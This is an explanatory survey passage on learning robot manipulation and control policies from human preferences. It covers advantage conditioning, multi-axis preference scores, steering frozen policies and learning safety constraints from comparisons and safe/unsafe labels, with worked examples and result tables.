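Folding clothes is a better test of adapting to preferences, because people fold the same shirt in different ways and each way can be correct. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* studies how to adapt a diffusion policy to one person's way of folding. A real two-armed robot first learned a standard way to fold each type of garment from 100 demonstrations. The researchers then adapted the policy to each of several preferred styles, using 60 demonstrations of that style and 60 of a style the user did not want.

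These demonstrations are hard to pair because cloth rarely lies in exactly the same shape twice. The study compares three existing losses that handle this differently. DPO uses single pairs. Relative preference optimization (RPO) compares each preferred example with every rejected one in the batch and gives more weight to those with similar camera images. KTO labels each example separately, so it doesn't require pairs. The study's own method, RKO, also labels examples separately but gives more weight to those that resemble examples with the opposite label. A half-folded shirt that could still be folded in either style therefore counts for more than one whose style is already obvious.

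The preference methods, especially RKO, performed better than ordinary diffusion training and needed fewer demonstrations. However, the ordinary policy learned only from the preferred demonstrations, so the preference methods had twice as many recordings to learn from. Being able to use recordings of the unwanted style is an advantage if they already exist, but less of one if someone has to demonstrate that style first.

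Unlike takeovers, these labels express a preference between two successful results. But the user still has to demonstrate the preferred style, and the method learns one style at a time. When several people's preferences conflict, a single policy cannot satisfy all of them. To address this case, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, 2025) trains diffusion policies directly on preferences while limiting the influence of inconsistent labels from different groups of users. The paper tests this method in simulation and on real robots.

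## Fine-tuning policies through a learned score: conditioning, weighting and steering

The clothes-folding policy had to learn each preferred style separately. With a learned score, a policy can train on good and bad recordings together and still favour the good ones, without full online reinforcement learning. Developers can give the policy the score as an extra input and set that input to a high value at run time, use the score to weight training examples in imitation learning, or use it to steer the policy's actions at run time without changing the policy itself.

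### Asking for a good action

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gave a large VLA its score as text. Its method, RECAP, scores task outcome and time, not preferences. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure. Each step subtracts one point, and a failure subtracts many more. A value network learns to predict the remaining total from the camera images, so when an attempt is going well, its output is roughly minus the number of steps left.

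Suppose the network predicts that a task will take 40 more steps, the robot spends 10 steps on an action chunk, and the network then predicts 25 more. The chunk reduced the predicted number of remaining steps by 15 but took only 10, so its advantage is +5. RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns from all the recorded actions by ordinary imitation, and during deployment its input always contains the positive text. This technique is called *advantage conditioning*.

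Bayes' rule shows what the text does. If $I$ means that an action has the positive label,

$$\pi(a \mid s, I) = \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{p(I \mid s, a)}{p(I \mid s)}$$

Suppose the arm is at a drawer handle, where 20% of the recorded actions pull and 80% hesitate. If 75% of the pulls and 25% of the hesitations are labelled positive, then 35% of all actions are positive. Asking for a positive action raises the chance of a pull from 20% to $0.20 \times 0.75 / 0.35$, or 43%. *Classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation, strengthens this effect by raising each action's factor ($0.75 / 0.35$ for a pull, $0.25 / 0.35$ for a hesitation) to a power $w$ and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. With $w = 2$, the chance of a pull is 69%. Guidance uses the policy's predictions both with and without the label, so RECAP omits the label from some training examples.

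On real robots, practice with RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Another test counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. People can therefore use the success label to teach a preference about how to fold, provided they first turn it into a yes-or-no rule.

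### Conditioning or weighting

*ALOE* (2026), which applies advantage-weighted imitation to large flow-matching policies, notes that weighting only makes recorded actions more likely. Weighting gives a bad action little influence, whereas conditioning also uses it as an example of "negative" behavior. When Amin and colleagues used both methods to train T-shirt-folding policies on the same data, the policy trained with weighting was much slower.

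Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *STEAM*, made a similar comparison with a real two-armed robot folding towels. Their score came from the timing of expert demonstrations, with no preference labels. Plain imitation succeeded 33% of the time, weighting 73%, and conditioning with guidance 92%. The researchers think the weights were too similar to suppress bad moments, because the scores only range from −1 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the best moment would count just 7.4 times as much as the worst. A lower temperature would increase that ratio, so the gap between weighting and conditioning may partly reflect the temperature setting.

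The quality of the score matters at least as much. In the same study, policies conditioned on RECAP's score averaged 50% over four tasks, compared with 53% for Robometer's score and 84% for STEAM's. *DistAL* (2026) also keeps the conditioning but changes the score, rating each moment by how closely the camera image resembles the policy's training data. In the FlowPRO experiments, advantage conditioning scored two to seven points lower than training on preferred and rejected actions.

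Developers also have to choose how sharply to separate good data from bad. *ROVE* (2026), which uses advantage conditioning on humanoid robots, labels the top 30% of action chunks positive. *AWLS* (2026) tested weighted imitation in simulation. Keeping only the best half of the demonstrations helped, but keeping all of them with graded weights worked better. Shuffling the weights among the examples removed the benefit, so the gain came from the scores themselves.

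### A separate score for each quality

RECAP's score cannot distinguish a careful success from a careless one that takes equally long. The method in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, FPL for short, conditions the policy on several scores instead, all learned from human comparisons. It works in rounds:

1. Annotators watch two complete attempts side by side and pick the better one on each of several axes, such as speed or care. If they call the attempts equivalent on an axis, FPL drops that label.
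2. A reward model learns to score attempts on every axis.
3. The policy trains on all the recordings, with each attempt's scores as part of its input.
4. The new policy makes more attempts, which annotators compare in the next round.

The reward model is a fine-tuned vision-language model that takes the images and the name of an axis, so labels for "speed" can also inform its scores for "fast". For attempts $A$ and $B$ compared on axes $l_1, \dots, l_K$, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss summed over the axes:

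$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\Big((2y_k - 1)\big(r(A \mid l_k) - r(B \mid l_k)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $A$ on axis $l_k$ and 0 if they preferred $B$. The policy then learns to reproduce each recorded action given the scores of the attempt it came from:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, l_1, r(\tau \mid l_1), \dots, l_K, r(\tau \mid l_K)\big)\right]$$

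FPL rescales the scores on each axis to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and writes them into the instruction. "Fast: 1.2" means 1.2 standard deviations above the mean speed score. At deployment, the user can request high scores on every axis or change the score on one axis without retraining. Unlike an advantage, each score describes a whole attempt, so a clumsy moment in a good attempt gets the same scores as the rest of it.

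The researchers tested FPL on four tasks with a real Franka arm, using a π0.5 policy and human labels. The baselines included imitation of the demonstrations, with or without the robot's own successful attempts. Two others used FPL's training method with a single "overall quality" axis. These are the success rates with 20 attempts per method and task:

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
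|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 points higher than that of the next best method, imitation of successful attempts. The cube task inflates this gap, which is 33 points without it. In that task, the robot had to put the cube in whichever of three bowls the user requested, and a score for overall quality contains no information about which bowl that is.

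Each FPL comparison yields several labels, so the researchers also gave the overall-preference baseline extra pairs to match the number of labels. For toast, FPL used 295 pairs with 1,477 axis labels, and the baseline used 1,492 pairs with one label each. With the extra pairs, the baseline's success rate rose only from 0% to 10%. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Collecting more overall preferences does not settle how to weigh hygiene against dropping the toast. For the shorts, matching the number of labels in full would have cost too much, so the baseline got only 1,336.

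Annotators gave axis labels about 1.85 times as fast as overall labels, because they watched each pair only once. Labeling a pair on five axes would still take about 2.7 times as long as giving it one overall label. Despite the name, the axes were freeform only for the toast task, where annotators came up with 41 different names for a handful of qualities. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for the other three tasks.

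### What the simulated tests add

The real-robot tests did not include advantage conditioning or weighted imitation, but the simulated ones did. In one task, a robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order without dropping them. In another, it had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, although the demonstrations were fast only for the left-hand peg. The inverted version asked the same policy to use the left-hand peg. The last two columns show successes per 300 time steps:

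| Method | Rearranging objects | Right peg | Left peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4% | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Imitation with successful attempts | 9% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Weighted imitation, FPL's scores | 18% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Advantage conditioning | 17% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 73% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall preference, same number of labels | 79% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| FPL | 84% | 1.19 | 1.24 |

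Weighted imitation with FPL's scores, averaged over the axes, reached only 18% on the rearranging task, so how a policy uses scores can matter as much as what they measure. Advantage conditioning did no better, probably because the data contained few complete successes. Separate axes added little on this task, since FPL's five-point lead over the matched baseline is within the variation between three training runs.

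Their benefit is clearer with the pegs. FPL placed the nut on the right-hand peg at the speed of the left-hand demonstrations, finishing in about 253 steps, compared with more than 390 for the overall-preference policies. Those policies lacked control over speed, but they placed the nut on the requested peg in 89% to 97% of attempts, perhaps because a low requested score selects the other peg. The paper nonetheless presents FPL as the only method that performs well on both pegs.

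FPL still needs new comparisons for every task. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a preference recognizer together with the policy on a labeled task, then uses the recognizer to label demonstrations of a new task. The adapted policy can respond to the same preferences without further annotation.

### Peeling fruit to an expert's taste

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, used weighted imitation for peeling, a task whose quality is hard to put into a formula. A real Kinova arm first learned from people steering it through 150 strokes on apples and 200 on potatoes. One expert then labeled the recordings with ratings instead of pairwise choices. Each half-second of peeling got one of six thickness labels, and each stroke got a score from 0 to 9 for its overall appearance.

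Lookup tables turn both labels into numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is usually their weighted average. For apples, thickness has a weight of 0.85 and the overall score 0.15. A moment of ideal thickness (1.0) in a short, thick peel (0.4) therefore earns 0.91. If a moment earns less than 0.1 for thickness, the overall score does not count. A small network learns to predict this reward by regression. On held-out recordings, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's labels.

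The original policy then stays frozen, and a second network learns a small correction $a^{\text{res}}$ to add to its action:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[w_t \big\lVert a_t^{\text{res}} - (a_t - a_t^{\text{base}}) \big\rVert^2\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t \lVert a_t^{\text{res}} \rVert^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\beta r_t}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\beta r_t}]}$$

The correction should close the gap between the policy's action $a_t^{\text{base}}$ and the recorded action $a_t$, especially where the predicted reward $r_t$ is high. The last term keeps corrections small so that the arm retains its existing contact skills.

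A peel counted as a success if a person scored it above 3. The table shows success rates, with average scores in brackets:

| Policy | Apple | Potato |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60% (3.8) | 80% (5.9) |
| Thickness labels only | 40% (3.8) | 60% (4.0) |
| Overall score only | 0% (1.4) | 60% (4.4) |
| Both, imitating only high-reward steps | 0% (1.0) | 80% (5.2) |
| Both, weighted | 100% (7.1) | 100% (7.3) |

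The abstract's gain of "up to 40%" is the rise in success rate from 60% to 100% on apples. Each figure comes from five trials, so the gain is two more successful apples, and the confidence intervals overlap. The near doubling of the average apple score is better evidence that the peels improved. But the lookup tables and weights are partly a hand-engineered reward, set separately for each kind of produce, and nobody tested whether other people would agree with the expert.

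### Steering a frozen policy

The scorer that *PreferenceFlow* uses to guide a frozen π0.5 policy learns to give a person's correction a higher score $F(s,a)$ than the action chunk the policy would have produced from the same starting point. PreferenceFlow then uses this score to adjust every step from noise to action. At step $t$, it estimates the finished action $\hat a$ from the partly formed action $a_t$ and the policy's output $v$, then adds a push towards a higher score:

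$$\hat a = a_t + (1-t)\,v, \qquad a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\,\big(v + \lambda \nabla_{\hat a} F(s, \hat a)\big)$$

The preference loss leaves the slope of the score unconstrained. A network can rank every pair correctly and still have slopes so steep that guidance pushes the action far off course. PreferenceFlow therefore penalizes steep slopes near the corrections and any slope near expert demonstrations, where the policy's actions need no correction. Without the penalty near the corrections, success fell from 90.5% to 15% at the same guidance strength. Without the penalty near the demonstrations, it fell to 5%. Weaker guidance recovered much of the lost success, but not all.

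The tests used a real Franka arm that inserted an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger. For each task, people supplied 50 episodes with about two to five seconds of corrections each. Over 50 trials per task, the frozen policy averaged 69% success and PreferenceFlow 90.5%. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the corrections reached 84.5%, so most of the improvement did not require comparing the corrections with the robot's own actions. When the researchers randomly reversed labels, success fell to 63.5%, below the frozen policy's rate.

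A simpler use of the same score did equally well. The policy generated five action chunks, and the robot executed the highest-scoring one, which gave 92% success. The frozen policy could evidently produce good insertions already and mainly lacked a way to select them.

### Moving beyond what the policy already does

If a policy never lifts a cube above 12 cm, choosing among its actions cannot produce a 20 cm lift. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, address this by retraining the policy in rounds. The robot makes 30 to 50 attempts, and a user selects the best of them. The policy trains on the selected attempts with a special marker in the instruction, and on all successful attempts so far without it. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two:

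$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{preferred}} - v_{\text{all}})$$

With $w = 1$, the policy imitates the preferred attempts. PrefPI uses $w = 5$. If this formula applied directly to height, an average lift of 10 cm and a preferred lift of 11 cm would give a target of 15 cm. The actual effect is less direct, but higher lifts appear, and the user can select the best of them in the next round.

On a real WidowX arm, three rounds of 50 attempts raised the average peak height of a carried cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Five rounds of 30 attempts cut task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. Rho and colleagues describe PrefPI as learning from human preferences, but height and speed are easy to measure, and the simulated VLA tests also ranked attempts by measured quantities, such as the height of a bowl. The results do not show how well PrefPI handles preferences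 that nobody can write as a formula.

In simulation, repeatedly imitating the preferred attempts without guidance barely changed the behaviour. But imitation worked about as well as PrefPI when the goal was only to succeed more often at something the policy could already do. Strong guidance also reduced success, by 20 to 30% in some simulated VLA tasks and to about 30% in a lifting task where the original policy's motions were almost identical.

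A controlled test supports the idea that variety in the original policy helps. Rho and colleagues trained two policies on simulated demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. PrefPI reached about 24 cm with more than 85% success when the demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, but only about 20 cm with roughly 50% success when they ranged from 14 to 16 cm.

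## Learning safety limits and costs from comparisons

A user who keeps selecting the fastest attempts, as in the PrefPI experiments, may also get a robot that collides with things more often. A policy conditioned on several scores lets the user request care as well as speed, but a high score for care does not limit the number of collisions. Constrained reinforcement learning sets such a limit by scoring unsafe behaviour with a separate cost function.

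### A limit instead of a penalty

The cost $c(s,a)$ might be 1 whenever the arm hits the cabinet around the drawer and 0 otherwise. The robot then has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the highest acceptable average cost.

Unlike a limit, a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward can be offset by speed. Suppose each second saved earns 1 point and each collision loses 5. A policy that saves 8 seconds by hitting the cabinet once beats a careful one by 3 points. A penalty of 10 would reverse this, but a policy that saved 12 seconds with one collision would still come out ahead. A limit of 0.1 collisions per attempt would rule out both colliding policies, however fast they were. But the limit applies only to the average, so it still allows one collision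 in every ten attempts.

Most methods train the policy on $r - \lambda c$, raising $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lowering it while the cost is below. Training still uses a weighted sum, but the limit determines the weight. A common version, PPO-Lagrangian, adds this adjustment to the PPO algorithm.

A separate cost can also carry over to another robot. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learned a cost with a simple simulated robot that had to reach goals among obstacles, then used it unchanged to train a four-legged robot. With a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true cost.

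### Where "unsafe" begins

Suppose a person is standing beside the drawer. The arm passes 30 cm from the person's hand in recording A, passes 5 cm from it in B, and touches it in C. Everyone agrees that A is safer than B and B is safer than C. Learned costs of 1, 2 and 4 fit these answers, but so do −5, −4 and −2. If the limit is 0, all three recordings are unsafe under the first set of costs and acceptable under the second. More comparisons would not help, because they do not fix the zero point of a cost, just as they do not fix that of a reward.

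Safe/unsafe labels provide the missing information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary attempt exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned cost of attempt $\tau$, the chance that a person calls it safe is $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$. Labeling B safe and C unsafe pushes B's cost below 0 and C's above it. The boundary then lies somewhere between 5 cm and contact, and only more labels can narrow that range.

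### How much worse one violation is than another

In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Every demonstration in a better group counts as preferred to every one in a worse group. Three groups of 60 demonstrations therefore yield 10,800 pairs without anyone comparing them pair by pair.

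The PBICRL method assumes a known task reward and infers the penalties missing from it. For each feature, such as whether the arm is inside a certain region, it estimates whether the feature is a constraint and how large the penalty is. It repeatedly proposes a random change to one of these values and keeps the change if the new value explains the rankings better. It occasionally keeps a worse value to avoid getting stuck. Each proposal only requires scoring the demonstrations again, whereas earlier methods had to train a new policy.

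An ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no way to express that one preference is much stronger than another. PBICRL adds a margin $m$ that depends on the two groups:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar r(A) - \bar r(B)) - m\big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward per step and $\beta$ controls how consistent the choices are. With $\beta = 1$ and a margin of $m = 3$, a difference of 3 in average reward predicts only a 50% chance of the recorded preference, so fitting that preference requires larger penalties. The person gives the ratio of the gaps between groups, for example that one gap is four times as large as another, and the program looks for margins that reproduce it.

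All the tests used simulation, demonstrations from trained policies, and ratios that matched the true rewards. In one test, a HalfCheetah received a penalty for running past position 8. The squared error in PBICRL's estimate of this position was 0.07, compared with 69.7 for an earlier method, which placed the boundary near the start. PBICRL took 55 minutes and the earlier method almost six hours. But PBICRL learned from 100 good and 100 bad recordings, while the earlier method had 200 good recordings and no bad ones.

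These experiments measured how accurately PBICRL recovered the constraints, not how often a policy trained with those constraints would violate them. PBICRL also produces penalties rather than a limit, so a large enough task reward could still outweigh them.

### Learning from safe and unsafe attempts

In RLSF, the method of Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator labels segments instead of comparing them, marking a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The method assumes that the safety limit is known and that each step has a cost of either 0 or 1.

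If every step of a 500-step attempt has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that the whole attempt is safe is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Training on such small products is unstable, so RLSF gives each step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. If a step appears $n_{\text{safe}}$ times in safe segments and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its chance of being safe is

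$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

An unsafe step never appears in a correctly labeled safe segment, so its estimated probability of being safe is 0. But a harmless step can also get a low estimate if unsafe steps often follow it. If reaching for the handle appears in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones, its estimate is 30/80, or 0.375. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to anything below 0.5, so the robot would learn to avoid the handle.

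These errors make the robot too cautious. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit under the ideal learned cost also does so under the true cost. The proof assumes correct labels for every state, so the guarantee doesn't hold in states the labels don't cover. RLSF therefore sends an attempt to the evaluator only if it contains enough states that are new to the feedback data, and queries become rarer as the robot finds fewer new states. With about 2,000 queries, this worked better than choosing attempts at random or by entropy. However, the evaluator sees a new state only after the robot has visited it.

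A script labeled all the attempts in the experiments, which were simulated. In the tasks below, each attempt received one label and the limit was zero. Violations are the share of steps that broke the rule:

| Task | Return, true cost | Violations, true cost | Return, RLSF | Violations, RLSF | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,705 | 0.19% | 1,409 | 0.29% | 1,925 |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% | 4,170 |
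| HalfCheetah | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% | 4,113 |
| Point Circle | 45.3 | 0.40% | 36.4 | 1.90% | 890 |
| Car Circle | 14.3 | 0.84% | 9.4 | 0.54% | 1,063 |

The true-cost results come from the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, while RLSF's are averages over six runs, which puts RLSF at a disadvantage.

Obstacle courses required far more feedback. Collisions are brief, and a label for a whole attempt does not show when one happened, so RLSF needed a label for every step. On the Point Goal task, it reached a return of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, within the limit of 40, but the script labeled 7,892 attempts of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps. A person could mark the collisions while watching, but would still have to watch all 7,892 attempts.

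### Why rare large costs disappear

A cost model can rank every attempt correctly and separate safe attempts from unsafe ones, yet still make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose nine attempts each have a true cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 200 because the robot got stuck against an obstacle. The average is 29, above a limit of 20. A model that assigns −1 to each of the nine and 3 to the tenth gets every comparison and safety label right, but its average is −0.6, so the policy appears to be within the learned limit of 0.

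The Bradley–Terry loss does little to correct this. The difference of 4 already predicts the right answer with 98% probability, so widening the gap barely lowers the loss. PbCRL, the method of Li and colleagues, addresses the problem with a combination of three losses:

- The *pairwise loss* is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with the safer attempt as the preferred one.
- The *dead-zone loss* is $-\log \sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$ for a safe attempt and $-\log \sigma(\hat C(\tau) - \delta)$ for an unsafe one. The offset $\delta$ pushes unsafe attempts further above the limit.
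- The *signal-to-noise loss* is $-\zeta\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat C)/H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the preference labels and $\zeta$ is a small weight. It spreads out the learned costs so that the policy gets a clearer training signal.

With $\delta = 1$, the push on an unsafe attempt with a learned cost of 3 rises from 0.05 to 0.12. Li and colleagues prove that this gives unsafe attempts higher learned costs and conclude that it recovers the long tail of rare, large costs. But the proof does not show that the learned costs are the right size, and neither kind of label distinguishes a disaster with a cost of 50 from one with a cost of 200.

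The researchers tested PbCRL in simulation with 20,000 scripted queries. Each cell shows return and then true cost:

| Task | Limit | True cost known | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 |
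| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 | 2,367 / 4.7 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 | 2,659 / 4.6 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 | 5,247 / 4.9 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on every task, while the plain Bradley–Terry model's exceeded it on all but Walker2d. On the Button task, the Bradley–Terry model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL (82% compared with 80%), yet its policy exceeded the limit by more than a quarter. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's low returns to its labels, which covered whole attempts. This is probably right, since RLSF had step-by-step labels when it did well on similar courses.

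The dead zone accounts for much of the gain. On the Goal task, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 cut the cost from 28.1 to 18.5. Collecting some labels during policy training also helped. When all labels were collected beforehand, the costs were 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both above the limit. PbCRL therefore saves the last 2,000 queries for attempts the policy makes during training and adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe attempts matches the labeled share.

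However, the recordings for the first 18,000 queries came from an agent trained with the true cost, which would not be known in a real application. The main results also assume error-free answers. When the researchers flipped 30% of the preference labels on the Goal task, PbCRL's learned cost distribution was slightly further from the true one than plain Bradley–Terry's.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) argue in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate over long tasks. Their method, PreSa, fits the policy directly to comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, without a reward or cost model. Relative to a reference policy, it makes actions in safe segments more probable and actions in unsafe segments less probable. It treats this safety objective as a constraint on preference learning. They report that PreSa outperformed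 earlier methods with both synthetic and human feedback.

### When nobody separates safety from the task

People who compare recordings may have different goals but agree on what is dangerous. For example, two users may want the robot to go in opposite directions, but neither wants it to hit anyone. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to learn this shared preference without separate safety labels.

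One approach assumes that each user's reward consists of a personal part and a shared penalty $K$ for every unsafe step. If $K$ is large enough, every user prefers any safe attempt to any unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on unlimited data will also score every safe attempt higher. For 100-step attempts with personal rewards between −1 and 1 at each step, $K$ has to exceed 200. A penalty this large rules out users who would accept a small risk to complete the task.

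The learned reward also contains the users' goals. If most users want the robot to go left, adding this reward to a new task that requires going right biases the robot toward the left. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the model ranks all attempts as that group would.

An alternative is to combine behaviours instead of rewards. An encoder converts one user's labels into a vector that represents their preferences, and a low-level policy learns to act according to any such vector. For a new task, a high-level policy selects a vector at each step and trains only on the task reward. Since every user avoided danger, the available behaviours should be fairly safe.

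Six simulated tasks tested two versions, Safe-VPL, which learns a reward model, and Safe-CPL, which uses contrastive preference learning. The true rewards generated the labels. In these averages, a task reward of 1 matches a method that knows the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 matches training on the task reward alone:

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
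| Equal blend of task and learned reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Learned reward from safety-only labels | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Labels about safety alone worked best, so it is worth asking people a separate safety question where possible. On two of the six tasks, the blend had no violations and higher returns than either new version. However, its results depend heavily on the weights and on who supplied the labels. When one group gave ten times as many labels as the others, the blend's average performance fell by at least 0.1, while the new method's changed by less than 0.02.

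Randomly flipping labels made the new method less safe but hardly affected its task reward, so someone who monitored only task performance would miss the problem.

### Unsafe examples and a real robot

These methods need both safe and unsafe examples to learn where danger begins. Lin and Brown trained deliberately unsafe agents to get them, and PBICRL required a group of bad demonstrations. Collisions do no damage in a simulator, but on hardware somebody has to stage them or let them happen. If RLSF overestimates the cost of a region, the robot stays away and never collects the feedback that would correct the error. If it underestimates the cost, the robot enters the region, and the correction comes from actual violations.

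In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), Cosner, Tucker and colleagues took a more limited approach with a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. A hand-designed safety filter changed the robot's velocity commands only as much as needed to keep it away from obstacles. Four parameters controlled how cautious the filter was. In simulation, setting them for the worst case kept the robot safe but left it unable to get past the obstacles.

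A person compared runs with different settings and labeled each run safe or unsafe. The program used these answers to estimate the quality of other settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. It tried a new setting only if its estimated quality was at least half a standard deviation above the safety threshold. Learning started with 30 rounds of three settings in simulation, which ruled out many bad settings before the robot walked. Seven more rounds followed in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, until the user was satisfied.

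The robot learned to walk between the obstacles using human labels throughout. But the experiment tuned four numbers in an existing controller rather than learning a cost function or a neural policy. The filter also made mistakes less dangerous, because every setting provided some protection. To improve the robot's progress, Cosner and colleagues gave up the worst-case settings that had a mathematical safety guarantee.

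## Scripted teachers and real people

Most studies generate preference labels with a script because training a neural policy usually takes hundreds or thousands of them, whereas a person can tune the four parameters of a safety filter by hand.

### Why researchers use scripts

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on six simulated tasks at five rates of wrong labels, with ten runs each. The label budgets add up to about 19 million answers. At three seconds per answer, one person would need about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. Labels from one run are also of little use in the next, because each robot produces its own clips.

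A script is also repeatable and makes success measurable. Lee and colleagues note in B-Pref that nobody can access a person's true reward function, whereas the simulator's reward can be used both to produce the labels and to grade the finished policy. But a flaw in the reward formula stays hidden. If the reward for walking doesn't account for a limp, limping won't be penalized in either the labels or the final score.

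The simplest script also assumes a labeler who weights every step equally, sees the simulator's exact state rather than a video, and always answers.

### Giving a script human weaknesses

B-Pref (2021) relaxes some of these assumptions with a more general teacher, which handles each pair in four steps:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher skips the pair.
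2. If the two totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws an answer at random, choosing clip $A$ with probability
$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\big(r_t^A - r_t^B\big)\Big)$$
4. It reverses that answer with probability $\epsilon$.

Here $r_t$ is the simulator's reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. $\beta$ controls how random the teacher's choices are. At 0 it picks a clip at random, and in the limit of large $\beta$ it always picks the one with the higher total. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps more weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50-step clips, the last ten steps get about two thirds of the total weight.

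The two thresholds rise as the robot improves. Suppose the current policy earns 400 points in a 1,000-step attempt, so an average 50-step clip earns 20. B-Pref sets the threshold at a tenth of that, or 2 points.

Lee and colleagues changed one parameter at a time and tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO on four simulated tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, even if the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did poorly when 10% of answers were wrong, or when $\beta$ was 1. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes the training labels less certain, barely helped.

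Cheng and colleagues later published scores for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. Walker and Quadruped scores are returns out of a possible 1,000, and the other two columns are success rates:

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Calls ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips pairs | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
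| 10% wrong | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| 30% wrong | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

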